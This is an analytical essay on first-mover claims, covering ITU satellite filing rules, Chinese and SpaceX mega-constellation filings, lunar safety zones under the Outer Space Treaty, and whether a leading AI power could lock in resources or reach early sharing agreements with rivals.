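At a conference in Egypt in 2019, the members added milestones for constellations in the main commercial bands. Counting from the end of the seven years, an operator has two years to launch 10% of its satellites, five to launch 50% and seven to launch them all. An operator that misses the first milestone keeps its priority for only ten times the number of satellites it has in orbit. If it misses the second, the limit is twice the number in orbit, and if it misses the third, the limit is the number in orbit. ITU publishes the dates for each constellation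 online, so rivals can see when each deadline falls.

A filing with the ITU works much like an inchoate title, except that the ITU sets a limit of fourteen years, whereas Huber left the "reasonable time" vague. States also agreed to the scheme in advance, so an early filing binds China, the United States and Rwanda alike. This does not show that early claims generally bind outsiders, because hardly any government is outside the ITU.

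### From Rwanda to China

In September 2021, when only a few thousand satellites were working in orbit, Rwanda filed for constellations totalling more than 300,000. The filing was linked to E-Space, a company founded by the American satellite entrepreneur Greg Wyler, which has since launched three test satellites. Rwanda's seven years run out in September 2028. Two years later it would need more than 30,000 satellites, while all countries and companies together now operate about 17,000. In *One million (paper) satellites*, a 2023 article in *Science*, Andrew Falle and his colleagues counted over a million satellites in about 300 filings from the preceding few years.

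China then filed for more than 200,000 satellites in the last week of December 2025. Almost all belonged to two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, with 96,714 satellites each. Hill, in *Weekly Wrap*, notes that the institute behind them was registered in China only on 30 December and had no website.

The table lists the deadlines for CTC-1, counted from the end of 2025. The last column gives the average number of satellites China would have to put into orbit each day between the previous deadline and that one.

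| Deadline | Satellites required | Satellites a day |
|---|---|---|
| December 2032 | 1 | almost none |
| December 2034 | 9,672 | 13 |
| December 2037 | 48,357 | 35 |
| December 2039 | 96,714 | 66 |

At 66 satellites a day, China would put about 24,000 into orbit a year, which would take more than 480 launches at fifty satellites per rocket. SpaceNews' *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites* puts China's 2025 total at 92 launches, a national record. CTC-2 would double the number of launches needed.

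If China has 1,500 of these satellites in orbit at the end of 2034, its filing, a claim on paper, would shrink from 96,714 satellites to 15,000 after nine years at full size. If it has 4,000 in orbit three years later, the filing would shrink to 8,000. If China ends with 6,000, the filing would cover only those.

During those nine years, the effect on other operators would be smaller than one might expect from the numbers, because satellites that have not been launched cannot suffer interference. The ITU's rules let a government record its frequencies even when it has not finished coordinating with an earlier filer, as long as its system does not interfere with the earlier one. An American company could therefore launch in 2030 and operate normally until Chinese satellites using the same frequencies were in orbit, when it would have to give way. The risk of having to redesign a working system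 later might still discourage investors.

*Satellite industry set for rapid expansion* (Cheng and Ma, 2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, stresses that China secures its rights only through technical review and launches. Other Chinese outlets described the filings as lawful and said they were not a final deployment plan, according to China in Space's *Chinese News Outlets Say Giant Constellation Filing Is Lawful*. SpaceNews suggests that China wanted to keep its options open and avoid being crowded out by earlier Western filings. The argument for haste was fairly sensible in this case, because filing is cheap, the rules reward it, and a government that changes its mind loses almost nothing. By June 2026, Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026) put China's total even higher.

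This mostly harms the system, because if every government files for everything it might want, no one can tell from the register what any of them intends to build. The members can tighten the rules at their next meeting, in Shanghai in 2027.

### SpaceX's million satellites

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio, for permission to operate up to one million satellites as data centres for AI. The satellites would draw power from nearly constant sunlight and send most of their data by laser. SpaceX described the system as a first step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power" (quoted in FCC, 2026).

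SpaceX asked the FCC to waive several rules meant to stop companies from hoarding spectrum. American operators normally have to launch half of a constellation within six years and all of it within nine, and post a bond that rises to five million dollars. The FCC also usually considers competing applications together, so that the first applicant cannot shut out the rest. SpaceX's *Waiver Requests* argues that these rules were unnecessary in this case because the satellites would use radio only as a backup, not interfere with other systems and claim no priority over them.

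The FCC approved the application on 25 November 2026, over objections from Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, but it did set milestones. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, 10% by 2035, 50% by 2038 and all of them by 2040, the same intervals as the ITU's. To meet them, SpaceX would have to launch about 365 satellites a day between 2035 and 2038, and about 685 a day after that. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* adds that the approval is limited to backup radio links and that SpaceX must submit more documents about debris before it can use most of the orbits above 600 kilometres.

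The FCC does not always enforce those dates strictly. Amazon had to have 1,616 satellites of its internet constellation in orbit by July 2026, and TechSpot's *Amazon just got a reprieve* (2026) reports that it had 331. In June the FCC waived the deadline but took away Amazon's spectrum priority until March 2028, as Stan (2026) describes in *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment*. Amazon kept its licence, and losing priority seems a fair penalty for being late.

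The FCC gave SpaceX no right to exclude anyone, and its licence has no force against a Chinese operator. But if SpaceX launched even a tenth of the satellites, later operators would have trouble finding a safe path through the same orbits. The best orbits for solar power follow the line between day and night, and the Secure World Foundation, an American research group, lists nine companies planning orbital data centres, including SpaceX. A competitor that had filed earlier would face the same danger from the satellites. States could limit that danger by agreeing on how many satellites each orbit can safely hold. The ITU cannot do that alone, because its job is to manage radio interference. The FCC said that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its own powers.

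### The Moon under the Outer Space Treaty

Three articles of the Outer Space Treaty matter most for the Moon, and the United States, Russia and China are all parties.

- Article I makes outer space free for all states to explore and use, with "free access to all areas of celestial bodies".
- Article II rules out national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".
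- Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests. A state that thinks its plans could cause harmful interference must consult the others first, and a state that fears interference can ask for consultations.

Huber's award rests on a link between governing a place and owning it, and Article II removes that link. If China ran a base at the lunar south pole for a century without protest, it would still have no title to the ground. It would keep jurisdiction over its base and crew under Article VIII. Article XII would require it to let representatives of other parties visit if they gave reasonable notice and offered the same in return.

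The treaty does not mention mining, and states disagree about whether removing ice or metal counts as appropriation. In 2015 Congress gave American citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, while stating that the United States claimed no sovereignty there. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Supporters compare extraction to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but no part of the ocean. They can also point out that the United States, the Soviet Union and China have all treated the lunar samples they brought home as their own, and hardly anyone objected.

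Opponents answer that taking a few kilograms for science is a poor precedent for an industry that could use up a deposit. Russia objected to the American law at the UN. In 2020, after Trump signed an order encouraging lunar mining, a Russian space agency official likened the order to past attempts by one country to seize territory. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put lunar resources under an international regime like the seabed's, but fewer than twenty states belong to it, including none of the three leading space powers.

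### Safety zones and the Artemis Accords

In October 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon and other celestial bodies. More than sixty countries have now signed. The Accords are not legally binding. Signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" and agree to use safety zones.

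A safety zone is the area around an operation where another party's activity, or an accident, could reasonably cause harmful interference. Suppose Japan plans to drill for ice near the south pole. It works out how far away a landing rocket could be and still blow dust onto its equipment, then tells the other signatories and the UN secretary-general where the zone is and what it is doing there. Anyone who wants to work inside the zone is supposed to coordinate with Japan first. Japan should adjust the zone as its work changes and end it when the work stops. The signatories also promise to respect free access to all areas while using these zones.

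In August 2025 NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, directed the agency to have a nuclear reactor of at least 100 kilowatts ready to launch to the Moon by the end of 2029. China and Russia had announced plans for a reactor there by the mid-2030s, and Duffy warned that the first country to arrive "could potentially declare a keep-out zone" that would hamper American plans. That December, Trump made it official policy to have a lunar reactor ready to launch by 2030. No country had put a reactor on the Moon by late 2026.

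Duffy's reasoning follows the general argument for haste, including its assumption that a rival's early decision would bind the United States. Articles I and II of the Outer Space Treaty would forbid a Chinese order to keep out. Article IX would still require American crews to act with due regard for a working reactor, and they would want to keep their distance from its radiation anyway. The practical question is how much ground they would lose access to.

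In its earlier designs for a lunar reactor, NASA assumed that astronauts could live about one kilometre away. For the Apollo sites, it has recommended that spacecraft land at least two kilometres from the equipment left there. In 2022 NASA named thirteen possible landing regions near the Moon's south pole, each about 15 by 15 kilometres. A zone with a two-kilometre radius would cover about 12.6 square kilometres, less than 6% of one region.

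### Is a safety zone occupation by another name?

The worry that a safety zone amounts to occupation is strongest where there is very little useful ground. Near the Moon's south pole, a few ridges and crater rims get sunlight for most of the year and lie next to craters that may contain ice. In 2016 the astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues described how a state could get nearly all the benefits of owning one of these ridges without claiming it. The state could lay a simple radio telescope, little more than a long wire, along the crest and then object that any visitor would disturb the observations. Others would have to stay away out of due regard for as long as the telescope operated.

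Huber defined sovereignty as the right to exercise the functions of a state in a place "to the exclusion therein of any other State". By that definition, a zone that keeps others out for thirty years looks like a small territory, whatever its owner calls it, and Article II prohibits appropriation "by any other means". Critics also think the Accords stretch Article IX, which obliges the state whose plans might cause interference to consult. A safety zone instead lets whoever arrives first mark out an area and expect everyone else to consult them.

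Defenders of safety zones have good answers to some of these objections. A state that declares a zone asks for notice and coordination, and the Accords give it no power to refuse entry, punish intruders or claim the minerals inside. For decades, the law of the sea has let coastal states declare similar zones of up to 500 metres around oil platforms, and these do not make the surrounding water their territory. Without safety zones, a lander could accidentally wreck another state's instruments, and the two governments would have to settle the matter during a crisis.

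Safety zones at sea also face limits that the Accords lack. A platform's zone has a fixed maximum size, and on the international seabed, Article 147 of the Law of the Sea Convention forbids arranging the zones around mining installations so that they form a belt blocking lawful shipping. The Accords set no maximum radius and have no rule against ringing a scarce resource. They require only that a zone be reasonable and temporary, and the state that declares it makes the first judgment on both. A zone around a drill that works for six months is hard to describe as occupation, but a zone around a reactor that powers a permanent base on the only sunlit ridge for miles would be occupation in practice, even though it could never give the state ownership.

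China and Russia have not signed the Accords. In 2020 a commentator in China's state-run press compared safety zones to the colonial enclosure of land, and both governments say that the UN should write the rules. But they are planning a joint research station with a reactor near the south pole, and they will want American landers to keep clear of it too. If the United States claims a certain radius for itself, it will find it hard to deny China the same radius later, so both sides have a reason to prefer small zones.

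American law makes coordination between the United States and China harder than it should be. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China unless NASA meets special conditions, including advance notice to Congress. The remaining forum is the UN, where a working group on space resources is due to finish recommended principles in 2027, before either country's reactor is likely to launch.

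## Claims that one AI leader might make alone

The United States and China could each contest the other's safety zones on the Moon. A country or company that pulled far ahead in AI might face nobody able to contest anything. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list ways such a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent:

- It could buy up critical minerals and sites for power stations, or sign exclusive deals for them, before others saw their value.
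- It could build huge solar farms on the high seas or in space.
- It could file very broad patents in unprecedented numbers.
- It could shape national and international rules while it still had the influence.

They think moves like these could make it practically impossible to catch up. They don't discuss how each move would keep rivals out, which varies a good deal.

| Move | Why others would comply | Who could undo it |
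|---|---|---|
| Exclusive deals | The host government enforces the contract | The host government, or a rival with another source |
| Solar farms at sea or in space | Removing them is difficult or dangerous | A state willing to use force |
| Mass patent filings | National courts enforce the patents | Each country's courts and government |
| Rules written early | States have joined, or need the leader's market | Members acting together, or a state that leaves |

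### Contracts, solar farms and rules

An exclusive deal binds the seller, as Lobengula's promise to Britain bound him in 1888. Uranium may be the best test of whether such a deal also holds back an excluded power. In June 1944, when few governments knew what uranium was for, Roosevelt and Churchill created a trust to buy up the world's supply. That September Belgium gave the United States and Britain first claim on the ore of the Belgian Congo, the richest then known. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the two countries controlled nearly all the good ore in the world.

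The Soviet Union ran its first reactor largely on uranium it had seized in Germany. It then opened mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia and tested a bomb in August 1949. A shortage of uranium probably slowed the Soviet project, so the deal had some value, but it could not cover ore that nobody had looked for yet.

The seller's government can also stop sales it once allowed. In 2023 Panama's supreme court struck down the contract for one of the world's largest copper mines, and the government ordered the mine to close. China refines around 90% of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. When it restricted exports in April 2025, some foreign car makers had to stop production lines within weeks. An exclusive contract for Chinese rare earths would not have protected a foreign company.

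A claim based on solar farms at sea would rest on their physical presence, because under the law of the sea any state may build installations on the high seas but no state can own the water around them. China's artificial islands in the South China Sea suggest how much a builder can gain without legal title. Since late 2013 China has added about 13 square kilometres of land to reefs there. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal found that one of them, Mischief Reef, lay within the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. China rejected the ruling and still has a runway on the reef. But American warships have continued to sail close by, so holding the reef has not given China control of the sea around it.

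The area a solar farm would need matters too. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans could raise the world's energy use a hundredfold. However, they assume 500 watts of sunlight per square metre and count all of it. With a more realistic average of 200 watts, and panels that convert 20% of it, each square metre yields 40 watts. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, so matching that would take

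20 trillion ÷ 40 = 500 billion square metres,

or 500,000 square kilometres. This is about the size of Spain and 0.14% of the oceans. A leader could therefore double the world's energy supply and leave nearly all the sea open to others. A hundredfold increase would take about 14% of the oceans, and by then the farms would be in the way of everyone's ships and fishing fleets.

Rules written early can last for decades. In 1945 five countries gave themselves permanent seats and vetoes in the UN Charter. Britain and France still have theirs, although probably neither would get them today. The Outer Space Treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, though MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on space by about 2027. The Charter and the treaty have lasted because other states signed them. If an AI leader wrote rules that other states didn't sign, those rules would be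 like US seabed permits, which bind Americans and hardly anyone else.

### What a patent can and cannot claim

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until twenty years after filing. In return, the owner must publish how the invention works. American law requires an application to describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it. This requirement, called enablement, limits how much one filing can cover.

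The US Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Amgen v. Sanofi* in 2023. Amgen, a drug company, had patented antibodies that lower cholesterol by attaching to particular spots on the protein PCSK9. It gave the exact composition of 26 antibodies but claimed every antibody that did the same job, possibly millions of them. The justices unanimously rejected the claims because other scientists would have had to find the remaining antibodies by trial and error. A company that described twenty battery materials and claimed every material with the same performance would probably lose for the same reason.

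A company might get round this by having advanced AI write out a recipe for each of a million materials. American law does not require an inventor to have built the thing, so accurate predictions might be enough. But the company would also have to name an inventor, and a federal appeals court held in 2022 that only a human being can be one. November 2025 guidance from the US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI as a tool. People can patent what they invent with its help if they themselves formed a definite idea of the complete invention. If nobody at the company had conceived of most of the million materials, it would have no inventor to name for them. Still, the Office generally presumes that the named inventor is the right one, so it might grant many such patents before a competitor challenged them in court.

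Patents are also a poor way to keep a hostile state behind. Patent offices normally publish applications after eighteen months, so rivals can read how the invention works. A patent applies only in the country that grants it, so a Chinese factory can freely use an invention patented only in the United States. World trade rules also let governments authorise use of an invention without the owner's consent, normally for payment. In March 2022 Russia set that payment at zero for owners from countries it considered unfriendly.

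A large number of patents could do more harm to companies that need to sell in the leader's own market, because they would have to fight or license each one. But a leader that wanted to stay ahead would probably keep its most valuable discoveries secret.

### If robots did the occupying

Many early claims to territory failed because the claimant could not put enough people there. Scurvy and cold drove the French from the St Lawrence in 1543, and Portugal could not occupy the African land it had coloured pink on its map. Robots could remove that obstacle. A state might announce a claim and have machines working the site within weeks, so it would gain control almost as soon as it made the claim.

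MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate how quickly a robot workforce could grow. They take a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the job of a worker paid $50,000 a year. It can work about five times as many hours, so it produces some $250,000 of labour a year, less perhaps $25,000 for running costs such as electricity and maintenance. It would pay for itself in under six months. If owners spent all the proceeds on more robots, the number of robots would double about twice a year. The number of automated factories would grow more slowly. If they take two years to build copies of themselves, and three-quarters of them are always doing so, their number grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half.

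These estimates are for machines that do not exist yet. In 2025 the same authors wrote that general-purpose robots outside controlled settings were about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. They expect AI to solve much of the control problem, and mass production to cut costs as it did for solar panels. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 20%, a $100,000 robot would cost around $2,500 after about seventeen doublings. They also think that if one country waived planning rules to grow at full speed, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

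If they are right, the long record of failed paper claims is a poor guide to whether a leader's claims would hold, because the leader would occupy what it claimed. The record of occupied land is more relevant, and occupiers have tended to keep their land, as Russia has kept Siberia. Huber's reasoning about Palmas does not obviously require a state's agents to be human, though no court seems to have had to decide the point. But hardly any territory is still open to a new title, so robots would mostly give the leader control without ownership, and its claim would last only as long as it could protect them. Rivals with cheap robots could also occupy land nearby.

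### The arithmetic of a head start

A leader that grew fast enough might not need anyone to respect its claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a toy model. In ordinary exponential growth, a head start gives a fixed advantage. If two economies both grow at 3% a year and one is ten years ahead, it is about a third larger, and it stays a third larger for as long as growth continues. The toy model instead uses growth that speeds up as it goes, with output at time *t* equal to

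*E*(*t*) = e^(*t*²).

A follower is on this curve, and a leader is on the same curve one unit of time ahead, so its output is e^((*t*+1)²). Dividing one by the other gives

e^((*t*+1)² − *t*²) = e^(2*t*+1).

This ratio rises with *t*, so the leader pulls away even though the follower does exactly the same things one unit later.

| Time *t* | Follower's output | Leader's output | Leader ÷ follower |
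|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 |
| 2 | 55 | 8,103 | 148 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 8.9 million | 1,097 |

The follower always stays one unit of time behind the leader, so at *t* = 2 it has the output that the leader had at *t* = 1. Whether the gap in size matters depends on what the leader can do with a twentyfold or 150-fold advantage before growth slows. If both economies eventually reach the same ceiling, the follower gets there one unit after the leader and they are equal again. The leader keeps its advantage only if it has used the interval to disarm the follower or take something the follower needs.

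The model also leaves out trade and copying. Followers often grow faster than leaders because they can adopt methods the leader had to invent. That would shorten the follower's delay, so the ratio would rise more slowly than in the table, or even fall.

### Outgrowing everyone from space

Some space governance researchers think the most important head start could be in solar power beyond Earth. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if panels in space captured 0.1% of the Sun's output and turned a tenth of that into useful work, they would provide more than a billion times the energy humanity uses now. Machines could mine asteroids for material to make panels, and the panels could power more mining. Under the Outer Space Treaty nobody could own the asteroids, but the treaty does not clearly limit how many panels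 one country may put around the Sun.

Suppose an operator starts with $500 million of equipment and its number of panels doubles every eight months. After four years it has 64 (2⁶) times as many. A rival that starts then would have to spend 64 times as much, or $32 billion, to catch up immediately. A rival that starts after eight years would need about $2 trillion. Panels closer to the Sun could also shade those further out, so the operators might fight over the inner orbits.

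The United States or China could easily afford $32 billion but probably not $2 trillion, so it matters a great deal when a rival notices. Thin panels far from Earth would be hard to see, and their owner could describe them as the power supply for an ordinary mine. But developing an industry that could do all this would take a long series of launches and tests. Asteroid mining companies today are small, and nobody has yet built a factory in space that can copy itself. Other governments seem very unlikely to miss the whole process.

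A second objection is that the contest would probably be over before it reached space. A country with machines that could build copies of themselves in orbit could presumably use them first on Earth, where industry still has room to grow a hundredfold or more. Under the toy model's accelerating growth, its lead might be decisive by the time it expanded into space. Every other country with the same machines would also have a strong reason to start at once, since even a year's delay would set it back so far. In that case, no one would get the long, unopposed run that the argument depends on.

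### Rivals could sabotage the leader

The moves on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list depend on rivals not interfering. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, however, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect any state that sees a rival bidding for dominance through AI to sabotage the project, and they think this threat will deter governments from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

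In their account, a rival's spies would find out what the project was doing. Insiders could then tamper with the AI system or its training data, or hackers could quietly spoil the training. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that its data centres need, bomb the data centres themselves or threaten other things the leader cares about. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a leader could protect itself, because data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles and underground ones would, they estimate, take three to five times as long to build.

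Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by accepting the assumptions of people who want to race. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, other governments that understand this have every reason to attack before the project is finished. A leader could avoid that risk only if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, if the leader kept an enormous project secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win. But a race that rivals think they can win is close, so the leader cannot count on winning it.

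Nuclear weapons make an attack on the leader more dangerous, but they do not rule it out. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an attacker might hope to keep a limited strike from becoming a nuclear war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the possibility that governments would risk nuclear war if they expected the leader to destroy their country's independence.

Past behaviour gives this theory mixed support. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, but did not, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare covert sabotage of AI with Stuxnet, a computer worm that probably destroyed about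 a thousand centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant. The damage slowed Iran's programme but did not stop it.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if one side saw the other's AI improving explosively. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again to avoid permanent subordination.

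Sabotage therefore seems most likely against the most ambitious claims. A solar panel programme that threatened to outgrow the rest of the world would give rivals a reason to attack the leader's data centres or launch sites, but a large batch of patents or a lease on a lithium deposit would not. A leader could therefore proceed in steps that are each too small to fight over, as China did in the South China Sea. Threats against AI projects would do little to stop that, so rivals would have to respond in ordinary ways, by protesting, building nearby or refusing to recognise the claims.

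### How long leads last now

Measured leads in AI are currently short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models. The top place on its index, which combines scores from many tests, changed hands about every seven weeks.

These numbers are based on test scores of released models. A company may have a better model that it has not released, so its real lead could be longer. The companies that have traded the top place are mostly American, so the frequent changes show that no single company is dominant but are weaker evidence about the gap between the United States and China.

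Weak security at the companies is another reason leads are short. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a five-level security scale whose top level means a company can withstand the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state. They report that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and that a few months of extra work would not get them to level four. A state that can steal a model does not need to spend years catching up if it has the computers and skill to run it. Competitors can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, without breaking in.

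A company four months ahead could still gain some first-mover advantages, such as by signing a mining contract or filing a patent. It would have much more trouble building enough to keep others out. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a power station or high-tech factory takes roughly one to three years to build, and the fastest example they cite, Tesla's plant in Shanghai, took ten months. At today's construction speeds, a rival would catch up on AI before the leader finished its first factory.

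### Whether a short lead could become decisive

Nobody can measure the leads of systems that do not exist, so the rest of the case depends on argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the view that whoever first develops superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else the "dominance doctrine". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether being first would be enough. If AI systems improved through numbered levels, a country at level 30 could plausibly dominate one at level 15. It is much less obvious that it could dominate one at level 29, and a lead of a few months is roughly that small.

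Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect the gap between the AI leader and its rivals to stay narrow. Each further gain may take more data and computing power than the last, which would make it easier to catch up with the frontier than to advance it. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and robots may not be good enough to make them quickly. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome all the countermeasures that protect a nuclear arsenal.

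The main reply is that a short lead would matter more if AI began to do the research itself. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a company running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works a hundred times as fast as a person. If this made progress even ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year, and they think the resulting lead could last for years. At that speed, four months would bring as much progress as forty months do now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that self-improving algorithms could produce a substantial lead this way, unless each improvement is harder to find than the last.

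This is a serious reply, but it is about progress in software, and most of the claims on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list require physical things such as mines, ships and panels. The toy model shows how fast the physical economy would have to grow. At time *t* its growth rate is 2*t* per unit of time, so output doubles every 0.69 ÷ 2*t* units. If the leader is four months ahead, one unit is four months. The follower's economy then doubles about every six weeks when the leader's is 20 times larger, and about every three weeks when the leader's is 150 times larger.

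MacAskill and Moorhouse think doubling times of days or weeks may be possible eventually, since fruit flies can double their weight in under a week. But they estimate a doubling time closer to six months for robots that pay for themselves. If output doubles every six months, a four-month lead makes the leader only 1.6 times larger than the follower. That may help the leader in a negotiation, but it would not force anyone to accept the leader's claims. A two-year lead at the same rate would make the leader 16 times larger.

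A leader could still gain a decisive advantage through software, without much physical growth. If it had vastly better hackers, it might disable a rival's power grid or weapons in weeks, then take its time building the mines and solar farms. But Katzke and Futerman think AI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when the leader would be most likely to lose control of it.

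Beliefs about the size of the prize also matter, because governments act on them before anyone knows the truth. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study a game in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The result depends mainly on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, and how uncertain everyone is about whether it can be built. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on their reading of surveys of researchers.

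When the two states are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. If the winner takes less, a smaller fear of catastrophe is enough for both to prefer a pause. This suggests that exaggerating how firmly a winner's claims would bind the loser makes a race more likely, though the game does not predict what any government will do.

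## An early agreement between two AI powers

The two states in that game can only race or pause, but real governments could also make a deal. The United States and China could agree now on how to divide whatever advanced AI eventually makes available, including the energy and minerals of space, while neither knows which of them will lead or what those things are worth. Of the current ideas about AI, this one most resembles the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Castile and Portugal signed fifteen months after Columbus returned believing he had reached Asia.

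Treaties often outlast the circumstances that produced them, so a hasty division could preserve the mistakes of people who did not know what they were dividing. But there is also reason for hope, because Spain and Portugal respected the line they agreed on in 1494 fairly well at sea, and much better than other kings respected the pope's. A state that wants to bind its rival therefore seems to do better by getting the rival to sign an agreement than by making a claim alone.

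### What a guaranteed half is worth

In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Forethought argues for signing early. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the paper's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1, and each is equally likely to win.

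The average result of this gamble is about 5,000 units, so it may look as good as a guaranteed half. But the first few units keep a country independent, and the last few thousand add much less. Forethought represents this with logarithmic utility, which means that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same amount, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and that of 1 is 0, so the gamble is worth

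½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2.

A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2, because 10² = 100. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times the minimum it should accept.

Both countries can prefer an even split even when one is more likely to win. If the United States has a probability *p* of winning, its gamble is worth 4*p*. An even split is worth log 5,000 ≈ 3.70, so the United States prefers the split when *p* is below about 0.92. China's chance is 1 − *p*, so it prefers the split when *p* is above about 0.08. Outside that range, some deal would still suit both countries, but it would have to favor the likely winner. If the United States were 99% sure of winning, it would want at least 91% of everything, and China should accept anything above about 0.01%.

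Forethought does not calculate how much risk of cheating would make a deal not worth signing, but the same arithmetic gives a threshold. Suppose China signs, keeps its word, and expects the United States to break the deal with probability *q*, leaving China with 1 unit. Signing is then worth 3.70 × (1 − *q*) to China, which is more than the 2 it expects without a deal as long as *q* is below about 0.46. China should therefore sign even if it thinks betrayal is almost as likely as not, because without a deal it already faces an even chance of losing nearly everything.

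These results depend heavily on how much a country dislikes risk. The table repeats the calculation for two other attitudes to risk. The figures in the first row are Forethought's, except the one in the last column.

| How each country values resources | Sure amount as good as the even gamble | Chances of winning at which both prefer an even split | Highest acceptable chance of being cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
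| By their logarithm | 100 | 8% to 92% | 46% |
| By their square root | 2,550 | 30% to 70% | 29% |
| In direct proportion | 5,000 | None | None |

A leader who wants to spread one ideology to as many star systems as possible might value resources almost in proportion to their quantity, and would gain nothing from sharing them. Most governments are probably more cautious, but the few people who make the decision might not be.

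Forethought also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. Under logarithmic utility, if each country believed it had a 95% chance, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division could satisfy both. But only extreme overconfidence rules out a deal. Two countries that each thought they had a 90% chance could still agree to an even split.

### Why waiting costs something

Forethought argues that an agreement to share, like insurance, has to be made before the outcome is known. A homeowner cannot insure a house after lightning has struck it, and a country that has already won has no reason to share. Most arguments for delay assume instead that people decide better once they know more.

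The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives the sure amount it considers as good as the gamble. This is 9,800 units at even odds, but it falls to 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, to 3,688 at 95% and to 879 at 99%.

The odds can change while the two powers wait. If both sides use the same information sensibly, they have already adjusted for any change they expect, so today's estimate is the average of tomorrow's possible estimates. But a move away from even odds reduces the gain from a deal by more than an equal move towards them increases it, so waiting shrinks the gain on average.

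Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and news next year will move it to either 60% or 100%, with equal probability. The gain from a deal is about 8,400 units now. Next year it will be 9,700 if the chance falls to 60% and nothing if it rises to 100%, an average of about 4,850.

The leading country still has a reason to hold out, since it may get everything once the news arrives. If the two sides always split the gain equally, the United States would get about 5,800 units from a deal today, but it values waiting as much as a guaranteed 7,100 or so. For China, waiting is worth only about 70. China could therefore offer the United States 8,000 units now and keep 2,000, and both would prefer that to waiting.

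This argument for acting early depends on the winner keeping its promise, not on a rival's claims binding outsiders. But it covers only knowledge of who is likely to win, and leaves out knowledge of what the resources are for and whether the division is a good one. Forethought accepts that people might make enormous decisions before they are wise enough, and regret both their reasoning and the result.

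Its safeguards are mainly for private deals. For example, people might be allowed to stake no more than 10% of their future share, or might agree to let a later AI model cancel a deal it judged badly conceived.

Two countries could limit a deal in a similar way and keep most of its value. Suppose they promise only that the winner will leave the loser a tenth of everything. At even odds, each then has an equal chance of 9,000 units or 1,000. On the logarithmic scale, this is as good as a sure 3,000, compared with a sure 100 without the promise. The narrower deal also reduces the temptation to cheat, because breaking it would take the winner from 9,000 units to 10,000, whereas breaking an even split would double its holdings. It would also leave open how anyone used the other nine-tenths.

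### Holding the winner to its promise

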